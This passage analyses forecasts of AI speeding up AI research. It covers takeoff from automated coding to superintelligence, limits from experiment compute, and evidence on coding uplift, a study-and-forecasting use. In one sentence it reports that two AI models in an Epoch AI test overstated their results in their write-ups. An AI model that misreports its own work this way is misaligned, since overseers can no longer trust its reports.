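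The February date deserves the least confidence. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the filter discards more than 96% of the model's runs, and a model that fits the evidence so rarely may have errors that the remaining runs share. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why the model had predicted so little acceleration. Also requiring the runs to match a speedup factor of 1.2 in May makes the forecast later, because it rules out the runs in which the speedup grows fastest.

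Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the research speedup would be about 1.4 or 1.5. That is close to the 1.3 implied by Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift, and would remove most of the reason for moving the forecast to 2027.

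## From automated coding to superintelligence

AI's help with research shifts the forecast date of automated coding by months or a few years. Removing that help delays the Automated Coder (AC) by about eight months in the AI Futures Model, and the superhuman coder (SC) by two to five years in AI 2027's model. The forecast date of superintelligence depends on it much more, because the speedup becomes large only shortly before coding is automated and keeps growing afterwards.

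### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that SC arrives in March 2027 and forecast three later milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matches the best human researcher in skill. It must also meet SC's requirements for speed and number of copies, which the AI Futures Project's later definition drops.
- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is further above the company's best researcher than the best is above the median, by a factor of two.
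- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

For each step, they estimate how long humans would need without AI's help, with a fixed number of researchers and no additional compute. They then assume the research speedup rises exponentially between its values at successive milestones. The table gives their medians.

| Step | Human-only time | Research speedup | Calendar time |
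|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The resulting median dates are July 2027 for SAR, November 2027 for SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. The 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The four-year estimate for the first step is a judgement about what a superhuman coder (SC) would still lack as an AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC is already a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), in which case the step takes no time. Otherwise, the company might need new training environments, which could take human engineers one to four years to build, or a scientific advance, such as a method that learns from less data, which could take up to fifteen years.

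The 19-year estimate assumes diminishing returns, with AI's research skill improving by a fixed factor each time cumulative research effort doubles. It also assumes that ten years' worth of effort produces an AI equal to the median researcher and five more produce a SAR, a 1.5-fold increase in total effort. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so total effort must grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, or 19 more years. If going from the median researcher to SAR took ten years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years for the step from SAR to SIAR.

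There is less evidence for the speedups. For SAR, a list of ways AI researchers could save time and compute gave a factor of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. Two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24. The increase from 25 for SAR to 250 for SIAR is based on a survey of eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked them how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25. SIAR is two of these gaps between best and median above SAR, which multiplies the speedup by 3.25², or about 10.

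### The forecast with smaller speedups

If a step takes H years at the human-only pace and the speedup rises exponentially from v₀ to v₁, the calendar time is

T = H · (1/v₀ − 1/v₁) / ln(v₁/v₀).

With the medians above, the three steps take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, a total of about ten months. The forecast's own median is about a year, mainly because its distributions have long upper tails.

The next table repeats the calculation with smaller speedups. Its last column lets research effort grow instead of holding staff and chips fixed. Effort grows 2.2-fold a year until 2030 and 1.6-fold a year afterwards, roughly as it does without AI's help in METR's simple model. The column leaves out the direct gains from training on more chips, so its dates are probably somewhat late.

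| Research speedup | ASI with fixed staff and chips | ASI with growing staff and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5 to 2,000 | January 2028 | late 2027 |
| Every speedup halved | end of 2028 | spring 2028 |
| Rises to 25, then frozen | early 2032 | spring 2029 |
| Frozen at 5, the SC level | 2050 | early 2031 |
| Removed | 2145 | start of 2034 |

Halving every speedup doubles the length of takeoff from ten months to twenty, so ASI would still arrive within two years of SC. If the speedup instead stays at its SC level, with fixed staff and chips, takeoff lasts almost 24 years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on AI becoming much better at research after it has automated coding.

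The year 2145 is not a realistic forecast for a world without AI's help, because it would require companies to stop hiring and buying chips for a century. If they keep adding staff and chips, removing the speedup lengthens takeoff from about eight months to almost seven years, which is still close to a tenfold difference. By comparison, in AI 2027's model with exponential growth in time horizons, removing the speedup made the wait for a superhuman coder (SC) only one and a half to two times as long.

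The final increase in the speedup, from 250 to 2,000, hardly affects when ASI arrives. If the speedup stayed at 250 after SIAR, ASI would arrive less than three months later than in the first row, even with fixed inputs. The date does depend heavily on whether the speedup can get well above 25.

### When progress accelerates without more compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose speedups for each milestone directly. Another approach is to estimate whether fully automated research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how large one would be. The outcome depends on the speedup when full automation begins, on how far software can improve, and above all on r, the measure of returns to research in Davidson's takeoff model. Progress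 accelerates only while r is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that such an explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. Even ten years of progress in one year is much less than AI 2027 assumes.

The disagreement is largely about r. In a simple model, each doubling of the research speedup takes

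b = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When AI 2027 came out, Davidson's estimate of r was 1.2, which makes b about 0.89. The AI Futures Project later found that AI 2027's takeoff model had used values of r equivalent to 1.56 and 2.77 at different points, so b was between 0.64 and 0.78. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute newer software needs to reach an old level of ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this misses abilities that older software could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute. That seems right, but nobody has a good measure of how much it adds to r.

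Chan and colleagues average the available estimates for three areas of AI research and start from software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. These figures imply that, after full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. The result is sensitive to how far the returns exceed the break-even point. If the margin were half as large, each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

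The true returns could easily be lower. The historical data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on larger training runs. The returns could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and a more capable researcher may achieve things that a larger number of mediocre ones cannot.

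### The AI Futures Model after automated coding

In the AI Futures Model, acceleration after AC depends mainly on research taste, because faster coding helps less as the company runs short of compute for experiments.

With Lifland's December 2025 medians, doubling software efficiency improves AI's taste enough to raise research output by a factor of 2^0.248, or 19%. Further progress has also become harder, and keeping software growth at its old rate requires 2^0.315, or 24%, more output. Taste falls slightly short, so each doubling of the research speedup takes

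2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the last. In the median case, then, research taste alone does not sustain acceleration.

That median is highly uncertain. In 38% of runs successive doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The model also gives a 38% chance (the match is a coincidence) of a takeoff from SC to ASI as fast as AI 2027's median. Fast takeoffs are more common in runs with early dates, partly because the same parameters make AI more useful both before and after automated coding.

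Unlike in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, compute keeps growing during takeoff in this model. The AI Futures Project published no run with the speedup frozen after AC, but the model's parameters allow a rough estimate of the time from AC to SIAR. The estimate assumes that at AC, AI has the median researcher's taste and doubles the speed of research, and that software would grow 3.5-fold a year with human researchers alone. In the middle column, compute doubles every year, which by itself raises research effort about 1.6-fold. In the last column, new chips and staff add nothing to research effort.

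| Research speedup after AC | AC to SIAR, compute growing | AC to SIAR, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as taste improves | 3 years | 11 years |
| Frozen at 2 | 6.5 years | about 180 years |
| Removed | 7.5 years | about 370 years |

Removing the speedup delays AC by about eight months and, after AC, delays SIAR by four and a half years. Compute growth matters even more in this case. Without compute growth, takeoff lasts 11 years even though AI's taste keeps improving. The three-year result with compute growth fits reasonably well with the model's forecasts, which give ASI a 43% chance of arriving within three years of AC and a 26% chance of arriving within one.

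Lifland raises these chances to 60% and 30%, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the economy as a whole. Even these slower feedback loops could shorten a takeoff that would otherwise last several years.

A modest change in the assumptions about taste can reverse the median result. In August 2026, after seeing early results from a new test of research taste, Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how much good taste is worth. With everything else unchanged, each doubling then takes only about 7% longer than the last. Kokotajlo's estimates are higher still, and the same formula then makes each doubling about 10% shorter than the last. With his estimates, the fixed-compute takeoff in the table lasts about three years instead of eleven. There is too little evidence on research taste to say which forecaster is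 right.

### The time needed to retrain

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model applied each software improvement as soon as researchers found it. But many improvements help only once the company has trained a new model with them, so the forecasters added a simulation of the leading AI model's training run. This somewhat slowed the predicted takeoff and made a very fast one less likely. Halstead also allowed for other steps that AI might be unable to speed up, by giving a 25% chance that the time from AC to AGI is at least six months regardless of the AI Futures Model's result.

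Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why such delays matter more as progress gets faster. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. Standard growth equations assume that each gain feeds back immediately, so they predict infinite ability by a specific date if returns are high enough. With a fixed generation time, progress can still be faster than exponential, but ability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain per generation. The explosive phase probably ends when developers can no longer shorten the loop.

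AI 2027 forecasts that the research speedup will rise 400-fold in about ten months, which is only enough time for three training runs of three months each. If the company had to train a new model to get each gain, every run would have to multiply the speedup by more than seven. With one-month runs, that factor would fall to about 1.8.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a similar conclusion from a growth model. An explosion in under ten months is much more plausible if training runs have already shortened to a month or less when AI takes over research. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by making it cheaper to run or by training it further. The AI 2027 scenario relies mostly on further training after SC. The need to retrain is therefore a good reason to doubt a takeoff of a few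 months, but it has little effect on one that would take several years anyway.

### Experiment compute as a limit

Limited compute for experiments is a more serious objection, because it could stop the acceleration entirely. Millions of AI researchers might have far more ideas than the company has chips to test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. They show that the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute.

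If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that the usual condition applies, and progress accelerates when the returns to research exceed the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because only labour's share of the returns counts. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort. Explosive growth would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, in which case human researchers could have started the explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

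They estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used more compute per employee, and the strength of that response indicates how easily one input replaces the other. The answer depends on how they measure compute:

| Data or method | σ using all research compute | σ using frontier-scale experiments |
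|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The second measure divides research compute by the size of the company's largest training runs. If researchers need to test ideas near frontier scale, each experiment now costs more, even though chips have become cheaper. The main estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

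Neither column is strong evidence. The main estimates use only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second column, because it means that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changed. The first column is sensitive to the choice of compute prices. Using different ones moves σ from well above 1 to slightly below it, which Whitfill and Wu describe as qualitatively similar, although whether an explosion is possible depends on which side of 1 σ falls.

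Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute among the inputs that could weaken the feedback loop, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* omits it from its model. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with frontier models.

### Whether research can use less compute

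The usual reply is that researchers would work differently if labour were abundant and chips were scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI coders to catch bugs before an experiment runs, stop failed experiments early, and favour projects that need little compute, such as building better software tools around existing models. The AI Futures Model does not include this shift, so Lifland gives it as a reason to expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts.

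Better extrapolation from small experiments could help even more. In Whitfill and Wu's framework, a company that can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. If that ratio stays fixed, it doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But if AI learned to extrapolate from experiments a ten-thousandth of full size, the company could run ten times as many as before on the same chips. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

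However, some discoveries are not visible at a small scale. Researchers who tested only small models could undervalue an idea like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. Moving to smaller experiments would therefore speed up some kinds of research, but the company would still need large runs for others.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's stronger argument is about research taste. If AI chooses experiments that are twice as informative, research goes twice as fast on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's estimates do not test this, because they assume all research labour is equally good. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that taste alone could eventually make research at least a thousand times as productive as the best humans can make it. They base this on the differences between human researchers and on seeing no sharp drop in returns near the top of the human range. Those differences are real, but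 extrapolating from them to a thousand times the best human productivity is speculative.

The earlier recalculation of AI 2027's takeoff shows roughly how a firm limit on the research speedup would change the date of ASI. Epoch AI's illustrative elasticity of 0.7 caps the speedup at about 5x for a given stock of chips, which corresponds to the row frozen at the SC level. With staff and chips still growing, ASI then arrives about four years after SC. If better research taste and experiments that need less compute raised the limit to 25x, ASI would arrive about two years after SC.

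## How large the speedup is in practice

Any forecast that includes a research speedup needs an estimate of how large it is today. Published figures for 2025 and 2026 range from a slight slowdown to a factor of about twelve. They differ partly because some studies time individual coding tasks, some ask staff how much more they get done, and others track how quickly the models improve.

### Trials and staff surveys of coding speed

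METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. They needed 18% less time with AI, a coding uplift of about 1.2. The 47 new recruits needed 4% less time, an uplift of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR thinks these figures understate the speedup, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that required doing some tasks without it. Some who joined did not submit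 the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

Anthropic has instead asked its own staff how much AI speeds them up, usually when it releases a model.

| Source | Period | People | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 0.84 |
| METR's follow-up | from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | 1.2 |
| METR's follow-up | from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 1.04 |
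| Anthropic survey | September 2025 | heavy users of Claude Code | 1.25 (median) |
| Anthropic survey | November 2025 | heavy users of Claude Code | 2 (median), above 3 (mean) |
| Anthropic survey | April 2026 | Anthropic staff | 4 (geometric mean) |

### Why the surveys give higher figures

Some of the gap between 1.04 and 4 arises because the estimates come from different dates. In September 2025, while METR's follow-up was under way, Anthropic's heavy users reported an uplift of 1.25, barely more than METR measured for its returning developers. The survey that gave 4 was about Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than any in METR's trials. Anthropic's code output per contributor also jumped around the time its staff got that model, from 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

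People also misjudge their own speed. Developers in the first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion in April 2026, their true uplift was about 2.7.

Trials and surveys also cover different tasks. In a trial, developers choose their tasks before they know which ones they can use AI for. Someone answering a survey counts everything they did with AI, including work they would never have done by hand. The economist Tom Cunningham calls such work "Cadillac tasks". Suppose AI helps a researcher make a set of charts in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. The researcher may report a tenfold speedup, although the charts were worth at most two hours of their time.

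METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Trials can err in the other direction. Besides the problem of who takes part, it is hard to time a developer who runs several AI agents at once, because the developer may work on something else while waiting for one of them. For Anthropic in the spring of 2026, a coding uplift of 2 to 3 seems to fit all this evidence better than 1.2 or 4.

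### More code and more finished software

Two studies from 2026 measured how much developers produce instead of how long they take. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse. But developers who have to double their output may also propose smaller or less valuable changes, which a count of pull requests would not reveal.

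Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

On these figures, 2.8 times as much coding led to 1.3 times as many releases. If Anthropic's eightfold rise in code turned into finished work at the same rate, finished work would increase by a factor of about 1.7. This comparison is rough because research is different from releasing software, but 1.7 is well below the 2.83 that Kwa calculated for output per researcher, assuming the new code was as useful as the old.

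### Research labour

Fewer people have estimated how much AI speeds up a researcher's whole job. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a speedup of 1.7, which Kokotajlo drew on in August 2026. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic was 2.5 from coding agents alone. By November, Cotra was citing Anthropic staff who informally reported a speedup of about 12.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

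If Claude did that 26% alone and gave no other help, Amdahl's law would give a labour multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. If it also made people 1.5 times as fast at the other 74%, the multiplier would be about 2. Time spent supervising Claude would lower both figures. The share rose so quickly that an estimate from early 2026 is of little use for predicting the multiplier at the end of the year.

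### Research results

AI does less well when it has to produce a research result by itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

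*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. These tests measure what AI can do alone, not how much it speeds up a person who chooses the idea and leaves the engineering to AI, so they are compatible with a sizable research speedup. They suggest that most of the speedup comes from AI carrying out ideas and much less from AI having them.

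If AI were making researchers several times faster, public records of algorithmic progress might show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected the histories of seven such records in August. The two closest to AI research track how efficiently people can train a small language model (nanoGPT) and an image classifier (CIFAR-10). Language models contributed to recent records in both, yet neither history shows a clear change in slope. The others include records for file compression, a chess engine and software for solving optimisation problems. None of the seven had sped up as the discovery of mathematical results and security flaws had.

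One of the seven has changed since. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found method that lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the result. The exponent applies to extremely large matrices, so the discovery doesn't show that AI training has become more efficient.

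The nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 records are evidence against a very large speedup across all AI research by August 2026. They are weaker evidence about the leading companies, which have better internal models, far more compute for experiments, and good reasons to keep their best methods secret.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR had much better access for its November 2026 assessment, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen of its employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

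Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main measure used, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

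*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now, but thinks other factors mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by a similar amount. Each company may therefore have had a one-time speedup from the same change in training.

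This would explain why METR's estimate is lower when it includes other companies, some of which had sped up earlier. It would also make the length of Anthropic's acceleration less informative about its cause. OpenAI's progress stayed at its faster, roughly constant pace after 2024, so reinforcement learning could also explain a year of faster progress at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, so outsiders can't tell how well they address this objection.

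Epoch AI has evidence that the 2024 acceleration depended on the kind of training. It found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which comes from a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. A similar comparison for Anthropic's models would help test for a general research speedup, which should also improve results in areas that companies have not trained for.

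Growth in an industry-wide total can also speed up without any company growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. A measure of AI progress can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

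In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering. By early November, Cotra reports, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had reached the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

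### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

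Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in effective compute, so the fall should have slowed down if effective compute had kept growing at a steady rate.

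The fit can show when the change happened, but it cannot separate AI assistance from other causes. One such cause is that progress in the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from more reasoning.

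In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that a delay in OpenAI's pretraining is enough to explain the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and it kept adding chips. In March 2026 it trained a model that used this research, which its president described as two years of work coming to fruition at once. It then had enough unused compute to scale up further over the next five or six months. gw calls this the explanation to beat and argues that the report by Cotra and colleagues should have included it.

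OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results had about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Loss therefore fell by about 0.04 a year on average over the three and a half years from GPT-4's release to the autumn of 2026, only about twice the rate Cotra and colleagues found for the years before February 2026. If many of the improvements in the 2026 models date from 2023 to 2025, this average is a better guide to the pace of research than the recent slope.

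Pachocki's outlook also fits this explanation. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. This suggests he does not think AI has already caused one in pretraining, though it may well have helped with the engineering behind the 2026 models.

The data have other weaknesses. OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small, and Mowshowitz notes that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this. Anthropic's chief science officer points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The sevenfold figure therefore describes one part of AI development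 at one company, and it would be a mistake to use it as a research speedup.

### From coding uplift to the pace of progress

The coding figures need converting before they can be compared with METR's estimate of overall progress. The calculation below starts from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026.

1. **Coding to research labour.** Assume that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that researchers keep the same mix of work. The job then takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of its former time, so research labour is 1.6 times as productive.
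2. **Research labour to research speedup.** Assume that experiment compute is the same with or without AI's help, and that labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Kwa's conversion. The research speedup is 1.6^0.55, or about 1.30.
3. **Research speedup to overall progress.** Assume that software accounts for half of AI progress and that compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Overall progress is then (1 + 1.30)/2, or about 1.15 times as fast.

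Staff who code four times as fast therefore produce about fourteen months of progress in a year. The next table applies the same assumptions to other estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

| Coding uplift | Research labour | Research speedup | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (METR's returning developers) | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo, August 2026) | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff, April 2026) | 1.6 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
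| Unlimited | 2 | 1.46 | 1.23 |

The AI Futures Model gives a research speedup of 1.3 for a coding uplift of 2, higher than the table's 1.17, because it models faster coding as directly speeding up experiments instead of treating coding as half of the job.

These assumptions may be too pessimistic. Researchers might do more coding now that AI makes it faster, which in Kwa's production function multiplies effective labour by 2 instead of 1.6. AI might also make the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, and software might account for two thirds of progress. With all three changes, a coding uplift of 4 makes research about 1.57 times as fast and overall progress about 1.38 times as fast. Diminishing returns would gradually reduce these gains unless AI's help kept growing.

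Even the optimistic version falls short of the factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's assessment. That factor requires a research speedup of 2 to 2.4, which in turn requires research labour to be 3.7 to 4.9 times as productive. If researchers keep the same mix of work, infinitely fast coding can only double their productivity. Even then, the other half of their job, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, would have to go about twice as fast to make up the difference. Either AI already helps a great deal with that work, or it has contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

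Cotra makes a similar calculation in the opposite direction and accepts the larger number. She starts from overall progress twice as fast, which she estimates requires software research to go two to three times as fast. Because she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, labour has to rise by the square of that, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so she thinks the necessary factor may be around 10 after several months. She notes this is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report.

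Squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's range, and software accounts for half to two thirds of progress, the same calculation requires labour to be only 2.1 to 2.6 times as productive, before allowing for diminishing returns. That is close to Kwa's estimate and much less than what the staff report.

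If METR's central estimate is right, it provides some evidence about whether compute for experiments limits research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute, which rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit research. He still thinks compute could become a limit later. He also attributes part of the acceleration to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which case the acceleration would have required a smaller increase in labour.

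### The speedup AI 2027 predicted

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and twice as fast by the end of that year. In January 2027, a new model makes it three times as fast.

The conversion from Anthropic's survey gives a speedup of 1.3 for the spring of 2026, or 1.57 with the optimistic assumptions. The scenario's 1.5 is within that range, but only if the staff's self-reports are accurate. The main conversion gives about 1.23 with a coding uplift of 2.7, which allows for the overestimate seen in METR's first trial.

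The team behind the scenario reached a similar verdict in August 2026. They judged that events overall were moving 70–90% as fast as predicted, but the research speedup scored much lower than most other quantities, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The grade measures how far events have moved along the predicted path, so a lower starting point reduces it even if the speedup has grown quickly since. They acknowledged that this makes a single figure for pace less natural here than for other predictions. They had also begun to estimate the speedup from public and internal models separately, instead of using one number for both.

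METR's assessment three months later changed the comparison. A research speedup of 2 to 2.4 in October 2026 would be level with the scenario or slightly ahead of it. Mowshowitz describes METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario. But at the low end of METR's range, the research speedup is only about 1.4 or 1.5. The scenario reached that level in early 2026, so by this measure reality would be more than half a year behind.

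## Whether forecasts count AI assistance twice

Forecasters extend trends that come partly from years when AI was already helping researchers. A forecast counts that help twice if it treats such a trend as the pace of research without AI and then multiplies it by AI's full future speedup. Most forecasts from 2025 had little past help to count twice, but a forecast that starts from 2026 data has much more.

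### The size of the error

Suppose that AI made overall progress v₀ times as fast, on average, during the years a trend covers, and will make it v times as fast in future. If the trend's growth rate is g, human researchers alone would have managed g/v₀. The future growth rate is therefore

g · v / v₀.

A forecaster who instead uses g · v overestimates the growth rate by a factor of v₀ and underestimates the wait by the same factor.

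Suppose a milestone is 40 months away if the observed trend continues, and from now on AI makes software research three times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. If software supplies half of progress, overall progress becomes twice as fast, and a careless forecast puts the milestone 20 months away. The correct forecast depends on how much AI was already helping when the trend formed.

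| Research speedup during the observed years | Effect on overall pace (v₀) | Correct wait | Error in the 20-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 1 | 20 months | none |
| 1.05 | 1.025 | 20.5 months | two weeks |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 25 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 30 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 2 | 40 months | 20 months |

In the last row, AI helps no more in the future than it did in the past, so the trend continues and all of the predicted acceleration is an error.

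These figures assume that a speedup raises growth for as long as it lasts. With diminishing returns, some of the boost wears off, so a trend that forms after a few years of steady AI help includes less of the boost than v₀ implies. This makes the error smaller, but some remains while AI's help is still growing.

How much AI assistance a trend already includes also depends on the years it covers. METR's line for 2019–2025 includes several years when AI was almost no use to researchers. If the research speedup rose from 1 at the start of 2023 to 1.1 in early 2025, AI raised the average pace over the whole period by less than 1%.

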